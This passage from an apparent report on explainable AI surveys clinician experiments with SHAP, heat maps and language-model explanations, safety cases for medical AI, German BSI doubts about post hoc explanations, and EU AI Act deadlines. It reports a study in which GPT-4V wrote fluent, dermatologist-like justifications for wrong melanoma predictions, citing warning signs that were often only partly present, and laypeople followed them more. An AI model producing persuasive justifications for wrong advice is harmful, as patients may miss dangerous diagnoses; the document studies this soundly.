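The experiment's abstract does not make clear whether any of the cases contained wrong advice or who wrote the clinical explanations. If all the advice was right, the doctors who moved furthest toward it made the best decisions, but the results would not show what happens when the system makes a mistake. Authorship matters because a specialist who had read the patient's notes could add information that the system lacked, whereas a sentence generated from the SHAP scores could only restate them.

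The reported results support the conclusion that clinical explanations made doctors more willing to follow the system, but they don't show that patients would get more suitable amounts of blood. Testing that requires comparing decisions with a known right answer, as several other medical studies have done. None of the main studies of this kind used SHAP, so they are indirect evidence about it.

### Brain scans and a heat map

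In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of brain tumour, from lower grades on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, then saw an explanation and gave a final answer.

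The explanation was a heat map from SmoothGrad, the gradient-averaging method that appeared in the loan studies. Jin and colleagues chose it from 16 attribution methods because it was the most faithful to the model, so a poor choice of method is unlikely to explain the results.

The doctors were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and the AI alone scored 88.0%. Separating the decisions by whether the AI was right is more revealing:

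| Doctors' correct answers | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

The AI's prediction led doctors to correct 36 errors and to abandon eight right answers. The heat map then changed only 13 of the 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. In cases where the AI was wrong, the heat map restored, on net, one of the eight abandoned answers.

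Interviews suggest why it helped so little. The doctors could see which areas the model had responded to, but the map did not show what those areas were or why they mattered. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a highlighted patch was dead tissue at the centre of the tumour. He was confused that other dead tissue in the scan was not highlighted, and he could not tell why from the map.

The doctors could not judge the prediction from a faithful map alone, which supports adding a clinical reading. The test may have slightly understated the map's usefulness, however. Doctors saw the map only after answering twice, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

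Other studies have found more benefit. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites one in which radiologists who saw heat maps were more accurate than those who used the AI without explanations. But the radiologists with heat maps also overruled the AI's mistakes less often. Both results can be true if the AI is usually right.

### Fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis

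In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reading in plain language could solve the neurosurgeon's problem. The participants were 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

Members of the public looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave them advice that was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas behind a prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. These were the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

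| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation gave the largest overall improvement but did the most damage when the AI was wrong. It improved results overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. If the effects in the table stayed the same, it would beat a bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That is a good argument for showing it to the public, but the harm would fall on people whose melanomas were missed.

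The explanations were persuasive partly because they sounded like a dermatologist's. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the language model's explanation listed the standard warning signs, including mismatched halves. Xu and colleagues found that the listed signs were rarely made up entirely. More often, they were only partly present or hard to see, so a layperson would have little chance of spotting the error.

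The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and AI advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least from the written explanation (about 18). These averages match Zewe's report in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant.

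Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since physicians can check an explanation against what they already know. Medical students relied on the AI more on the same task, which supports this account. But accuracy of 11.5% also can't fall much further, and a physician who would have been wrong anyway can follow bad advice without lowering it.

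*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, adds that physicians became more deferential if they saw the AI's advice before forming their own view. The increase was largest for written explanations, at 19 percentage points. This fits the other evidence, but the study's measure of deference is crude. It counts people as deferential if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. With two such cases, a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss both, and so count as deferential, about 78% of the time.

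Other experiments suggest that expertise only partly protects clinicians from incorrect AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gained 3% in accuracy from correct advice and lost 7% from incorrect advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate predictions without explanations lowered the accuracy of clinicians' treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Withholding some predictions raised it to 55%, but the clinicians then missed more patients who needed treatment.

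Doctors who are sceptical of an AI's advice can also misjudge a case. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports what doctors did when an AI disagreed with their first diagnosis. Professors accepted its recommendation 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. But when the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. Acceptance rates alone would not have shown how often the professors were right when they rejected the AI's recommendation.

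### Better accuracy and false reliance

Help from a language model made physicians more accurate but also led to false reliance (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). Fluent text has the same two effects on the public. A clinical explanation of SHAP scores could also encourage false reliance, because it makes a recommendation look as if someone has checked it.

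*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not prevent this drop or help the clinicians recognise the bias. The figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves reduced accuracy.

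*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) discusses this research and concludes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but has not necessarily helped them tell right advice from wrong. The blood-product experiment fits the first part of this conclusion but did not test the second.

### Two explanations at the bedside

Doctors may also see conflicting explanations, as the data scientists in the loan studies did. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates.

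The researchers showed them two patients. For each patient, two attribution methods, which the paper does not name, listed the three main factors behind the same alert. For the first patient, one method gave the highest rank to the vital sign that later set off the hospital's ordinary alarm, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both methods included the vital sign but ranked it differently.

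The disagreement did not trouble the participants much. They would examine the patient after an alert whichever list came with it, and one senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 indicated that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This is sensible when the next step is to examine the patient, because the examination will provide better evidence than either list. It would be less sensible if the explanation determined the treatment, such as whether to treat the lungs or the heart.

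Because the AI's prediction was right in both scenarios, the interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would help staff recognise a false alarm, or whether staff would believe whichever list seemed more plausible. Participants said false alarms would quickly destroy their trust in the tool. Twelve also linked their trust to how well the tool agreed with their own thinking. This is a risky way to judge an explanation, because a wrong explanation can match a wrong first impression.

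The clinicians' requests were similar to those of the security analysts. They wanted trends in breathing rate and blood pressure, the patient's history and some indication of how certain the prediction was. Length of stay was less useful to them as a reason for an alert, because they already knew that long stays are risky. In children's wards, they also wanted the system to take account of parents' concerns.

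Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff. Most preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation because they found the chart intuitive. Yet some did not know what a SHAP value was, and they wanted the display to include normal ranges for the blood tests. A normal range is probably the simplest kind of clinical reading, and it lets the doctor judge the patient's test result as well as its effect on the model's output.

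### Building medical knowledge into the scores

Another approach is to make the scores themselves follow medical knowledge. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did this for a neural network that recommends insulin doses. Their method is related to KernelSHAP, but it also scores pairs of features, and it adds a penalty for scores that break clinical rules:

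loss = error in reproducing the model + λ × violation of the clinical rules

A panel of three specialists reviewed the explanations over several rounds, and engineers wrote rules based on the specialists' feedback and on published guidelines. With the finished system, junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Both groups became more confident. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations also helped the least experienced clinicians most.

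The penalty can remove scores that are only noise. It can also hide a fault in the model. Suppose a network wrongly lowers the insulin dose by one unit when blood sugar is high, so the score that matches the network is −1. A clinical rule requires this score to be zero or higher. If both terms in the loss are squared, the best score is:

score = −1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 9, the score is −0.1. The specialists' correction makes the explanation look almost harmless, but the network's recommended dose is still one unit too low.

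He and colleagues judged the explanations partly by how many of the experts' chosen factors they included. As with the buffer overflow and the TalTech alerts, agreement with the experts doesn't show that the model used the same reasoning. An engineer checking the network should see the unconstrained scores first and treat any score that breaks a clinical rule as a possible fault to investigate. The doctor can then see a more readable version.

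### A low haemoglobin reading

For a recommendation of six units of blood, SHAP gave haemoglobin a score of +2.5. A doctor who doesn't know the reference patients can do little with that number. The clinical reading, which mentions anaemia and heavy bleeding, connects the score to a medical reason for ordering blood. That reading can be wrong, but a doctor can compare the reason with the patient's history.

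Now suppose a nurse took the blood sample from an arm with a running drip. The fluid diluted the sample, the laboratory recorded a falsely low haemoglobin level, and the patient needs only two units. The SHAP scores and the clinical explanation are the same as before. The scores still describe the model correctly, but the explanation's claim that the patient is anaemic is now false. The explanation presents a number in the record as a fact about the patient, and it sounds more convincing than the score alone. The plant operators' assistant made a similar mistake when it confidently described a minor disturbance and missed a chemical overdose.

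A more useful reading would state that the recommendation depends mainly on one haemoglobin result, give the previous result and its date, and suggest repeating the test if the two are inconsistent. The doctor could then find the error before ordering the blood. A doctor who had written down "two units" before reading the advice would have an obvious reason to look for it.

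## Safety cases and product assessments: attributions as evidence

A doctor who checks a haemoglobin result is judging one recommendation. Before a hospital starts using a system, someone has to decide whether the system is safe enough, usually based on a safety case and a hazard log.

A *safety case* is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks this overall claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. A *hazard log* is a running record of what could go wrong, the controls in place and the evidence that they work.

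Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a model that estimates the risk of pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a few facts about the patient. Hospitals have fixed scanners in the radiology department and portable ones that staff wheel to patients who are too ill to leave their beds. Pneumonia is therefore more common among the portable scans in the training data, and the model could learn to treat the scanner as a symptom. The two documents might deal with this as follows:

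| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard log: hazard | The model responds to the type of scanner instead of the patient's lungs |
| Hazard log: possible harm | Missed pneumonia on fixed scanners, false alarms on portable ones |
| Hazard log: control | More varied training data, then retraining |
| Safety case: claim | "The model does not rely on the scanner type" |
| Safety case: evidence | To be supplied |

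A low SHAP score for the scanner type is an obvious candidate for the last row. Two documents from 2025 differ on whether to accept such evidence.

### A proposal for the NHS

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that the standards date from a time when software followed fixed rules that a reviewer could trace. They don't define what evidence a manufacturer should give about an AI model's reasoning.

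Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five stages:

| Stage | Evidence from explanations | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | SHAP scores pooled over many patients | Hazard log |
| Validation | SHAP or LIME scores for individual patients, plus checks that change the inputs | Risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' review of the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
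| Release | A summary that links the findings to the safety argument | Safety case |
| After deployment | Changes in the scores over time | Monitoring plan and reports |

The argument for the proposal is strongest at the first stage, because a hazard log can only contain hazards that somebody has thought of, and a chart of SHAP scores can help engineers think of others. If they are wrong about a new hazard, the only harm is an unnecessary investigation.

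Developers tested models for years using performance figures alone, and explanations then revealed that some models relied on irrelevant cues, says Wojciech Samek, who researches explanation methods. He was responding, in an interview with the German AI network Plattform Lernende Systeme, to the common comparison of AI with medicines, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding how they work because trials show that they are effective. One model recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark. A test on horses without the watermark would also have exposed the fault, but nobody had a reason to run that test before the explanation revealed the model's reliance on the watermark.

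The later stages are less convincing. Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Pooled SHAP scores showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count and little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. This risk went into the hazard log. After the model was retrained on more data, its SHAP scores were more balanced, and LIME's explanations of individual predictions matched what clinicians would expect. These results went into the safety case.

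The hazard was missed cases of sepsis, but balanced scores do not show that the new model misses fewer of them. To show this, the manufacturer would have to count how many sepsis patients with unusual symptoms each version detects. Scores that match clinicians' expectations also do not show that the model reaches its predictions the way they do, as the buffer overflow in the malware studies demonstrated.

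Gigiu partly accepts this, treating explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and saying they should complement tests of performance and bias. Gigiu also recommends reporting how stable the scores are and keeping each version on file. But the paper calls explanations core safety evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a supporting role. Nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service, and Gigiu suggests starting with lower-risk uses such as clinical documentation.

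### Doubts from Germany's security agency

In its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) questions whether *post hoc* explanation methods can be used securely and reliably to assess products or protect consumers. These are separate methods, such as LIME and SHAP, that explain a model after it has been trained. According to a summary by the industry association Silicon Saxony (2025), the problems include disagreement between methods and explanations that people can manipulate. The BSI does consider the methods useful for discovery in research and for improving models in industry.

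It can be reasonable to trust an explanation method for improving a model but not for approving one, because the two tasks tolerate different errors. Suppose 20 of 100 products rely on a dangerous shortcut, and the method flags 12 of these 20 and 8 of the 80 sound products. This works well for a developer looking for faults, because 12 of the 20 warnings lead to a real one. But an assessor who approves every product that wasn't flagged would pass 80 products, and 8 of them, or 10%, would be dangerous.

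The assessor has still halved the share of dangerous products, from 20% to 10%, so the method has some value. But suppose the suppliers run it themselves and choose settings that hide most of the shortcuts. If only 2 of the 20 faulty products now produce a warning, the assessor passes 90 products, of which 18 are dangerous. That is 20%, the same share as before the assessment.

### When the supplier chooses the explanation

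*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the suppliers' incentives. In a *cooperative* setting, such as a team debugging its own model, the people who provide an explanation and the people who receive it both want the truth. In an *adversarial* setting, their interests conflict. For example, a bank that has rejected a loan application would like an explanation that the applicant can't use to challenge the decision.

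The bank doesn't need to lie. Bordt and colleagues identify four things it can choose:

- the explanation method
- the method's settings
- the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, since many models are about equally accurate but treat individual cases differently
- the reference data, for methods that use it

To show how much the first choice matters, they explained one person's prediction from an income model with 12 features. SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while DiCE, which searches for input changes that would reverse the decision, gave the most weight to the ninth.

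As with the conflicting loan explanations, neither answer has to be false. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner has no correct explanation to check the bank's against. A dishonest bank could also manipulate its explanations.

This distinction explains much of the difference between the BSI and the NHS proposal, but hospitals can fall on either side of it. Bordt and colleagues treat a company that builds a diagnostic tool with doctors as cooperative, because both want it to work. The same company may be less candid when it submits a safety case, since its sales depend on the result. A SHAP chart that was good evidence during development can therefore be weak evidence when the company applies for approval. A company that expects to deal with the same hospitals for years has more reason to be honest than one making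 a single sale.

An assessor can reduce the supplier's freedom by fixing the method, settings and reference data in advance, or by running the method independently, though the supplier still chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues add that explanations are redundant if the examiner can query the model, because the examiner might as well test its decisions directly. This slightly overstates the case, because the examiner needs some idea of what to test, and explanations can provide it. For example, the group of explanations that highlighted "www." in domain names led researchers to the experiment that proved the fault.

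For decisions where society is unwilling to give the supplier any discretion, the only solution Bordt and colleagues see is to forbid black-box models and use ones that are directly interpretable or otherwise constrained.

### "The model does not rely on the scanner type"

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) worked through a safety argument for a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. Engineers normally check safety-critical software against a specification, but a machine-learning model often has no clear, predefined one. Explanations can help fill this gap by letting experts examine what the model has learned. Jia and colleagues concluded that explanations are valuable in such an argument but are not enough to establish safety.

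The claim about the scanner shows how this could work. Suppose the pneumonia model adds 0.3 to the estimated risk whenever the record shows a portable scanner, whatever else is true of the patient. The claim is then plainly false. In the manufacturer's test data, 2% of scans are portable. With the same data as the reference, SHAP gives these scores to the scanner type:

| | Share of patients | SHAP score |
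|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanner | 98% | 0.3 × (0 − 0.02) = −0.006 |
| Portable scanner | 2% | 0.3 × (1 − 0.02) = +0.294 |

The average size of the score is 0.98 × 0.006 + 0.02 × 0.294, or about 0.012. The scanner type would probably be near the bottom of a chart of average importance, although it can raise a patient's estimated risk by 30 percentage points. The explanation of any portable scan would show the problem, but a reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations has a 67% chance of seeing none for portable scans.

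The low average shows that the recorded scanner type has little effect on most predictions in this data. A high average would have refuted the claim, so the low one supports it, but only weakly, because the test was an easy one.

Even a score of exactly zero for every patient would leave a larger gap in the evidence, because portable scanners may produce images with different contrast, and the model could identify the scanner from that contrast. The score covers only the recorded scanner type, so deleting that field from the data would remove the score without necessarily changing what the model relies on. A heat map might not help, because contrast affects the whole image. Attribution maps had similar trouble with blurred backgrounds in the tests with planted cues. The impossibility theorem is a further reason not to rely on SHAP scores alone for a continuous input such as contrast.

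The manufacturer can get better evidence by changing the input. The simplest test is to switch the recorded scanner type for each patient and run the model again. In the example, the estimated risk would change by 0.3 every time, making the fault obvious. If no verdict changed across 3,000 randomly chosen records, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the field affects the verdict for fewer than about one in 1,000 similar patients, a limit that an average SHAP score does not provide.

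To test for clues in the image, the manufacturer needs X-rays of the same patients from both scanners. Taking extra X-rays for this would expose people to unnecessary radiation, but some patients will already have been scanned on both within a few hours. A radiologist should check that the two images show the same condition, because patients often switch to the portable scanner when they get worse.

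The third test is to run the model at a new hospital where scanner type is related to illness differently, such as one that uses portable scanners for nearly everyone. If the model uses a portable scanner as a sign of illness, false alarms should rise sharply. In a similar test, the password-guessing detectors that had worked on a university campus did not work on cloud traffic. Other differences, such as older patients, could also increase false alarms, so the manufacturer would still have to find the cause. And if the new hospital also reserves portable scanners for its sickest patients, the model could pass the test while still relying on the scanner.

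| Evidence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low average SHAP score | The recorded scanner type has little effect on most predictions in this data | Rare cases, and clues in the image |
| Switching the recorded type | The field rarely or never changes the verdict for similar patients | Clues in the image |
| The same patients on both scanners | The choice of scanner rarely changes the verdict for similar patients | Other makes of scanner and other kinds of patient |
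| A new hospital | The model works where scanners and illness are linked differently | Hospitals with other equipment or patients |

The original claim is too broad for any of this evidence to establish. A better version would be that, for adult patients, switching between these two scanners changes the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. About 300 pairs of images with no change in the verdict would support this claim at the usual 95% confidence level. The safety case could include the SHAP results as supporting evidence, with the reference data and a measure of the results' stability, as in the intrusion-detection studies.

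The example also applies to Gigiu's plan to monitor scores after deployment. If a hospital bought more portable scanners and used them for half its patients, the average score would rise from 0.012 to 0.15, with the new patients as the reference. The model would be the same, so it would be wrong to read the rise as a change in its reasoning. An alarm about the rise would still be useful, because a hazard that had affected one patient in 50 would now affect half of them.

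### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires some explanation of high-risk systems but does not mandate SHAP, LIME or any other particular method. Its main provisions on the subject are:

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Providers must make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
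| Article 14 | Providers must enable human overseers to interpret the output correctly and override it | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 26(2) | Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86 | Organisations that use the system must explain certain decisions to the people affected | August 2, 2026 |

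The European Commission's text of *Article 13* also requires the instructions for use to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Its text of *Article 14* mentions interpretation tools as one aid for overseers and requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The hospital experiments suggest these two aims can conflict, since a persuasive explanation can increase reliance on wrong advice. The requirement for competent overseers, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is therefore at least as important as the tools.

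*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. They start in August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, including medical devices, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. The pneumonia model would probably belong to this second group if the manufacturer sold it in the EU. The amendment also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, but the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

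Article 86 has a different start date because it is in another chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment left the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 unchanged. The Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

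The right may be of little use for now. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, as Bordt and colleagues explain.

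Article 86 also would not entitle a patient to an explanation of a decision based on the pneumonia model discussed earlier if the model counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. According to the law firm Steptoe, the article excludes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Residents supplied by a water plant would therefore have no right under this article to an explanation concerning the plant's AI safety system, even though the plant's operators could be entitled to information about it.

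The Act largely lets the bank choose how to explain its decision to a rejected loan applicant. The technical standards could narrow that choice. The BSI wrote its white paper partly to warn the experts implementing the Act in practice about the limits of post hoc explanations.
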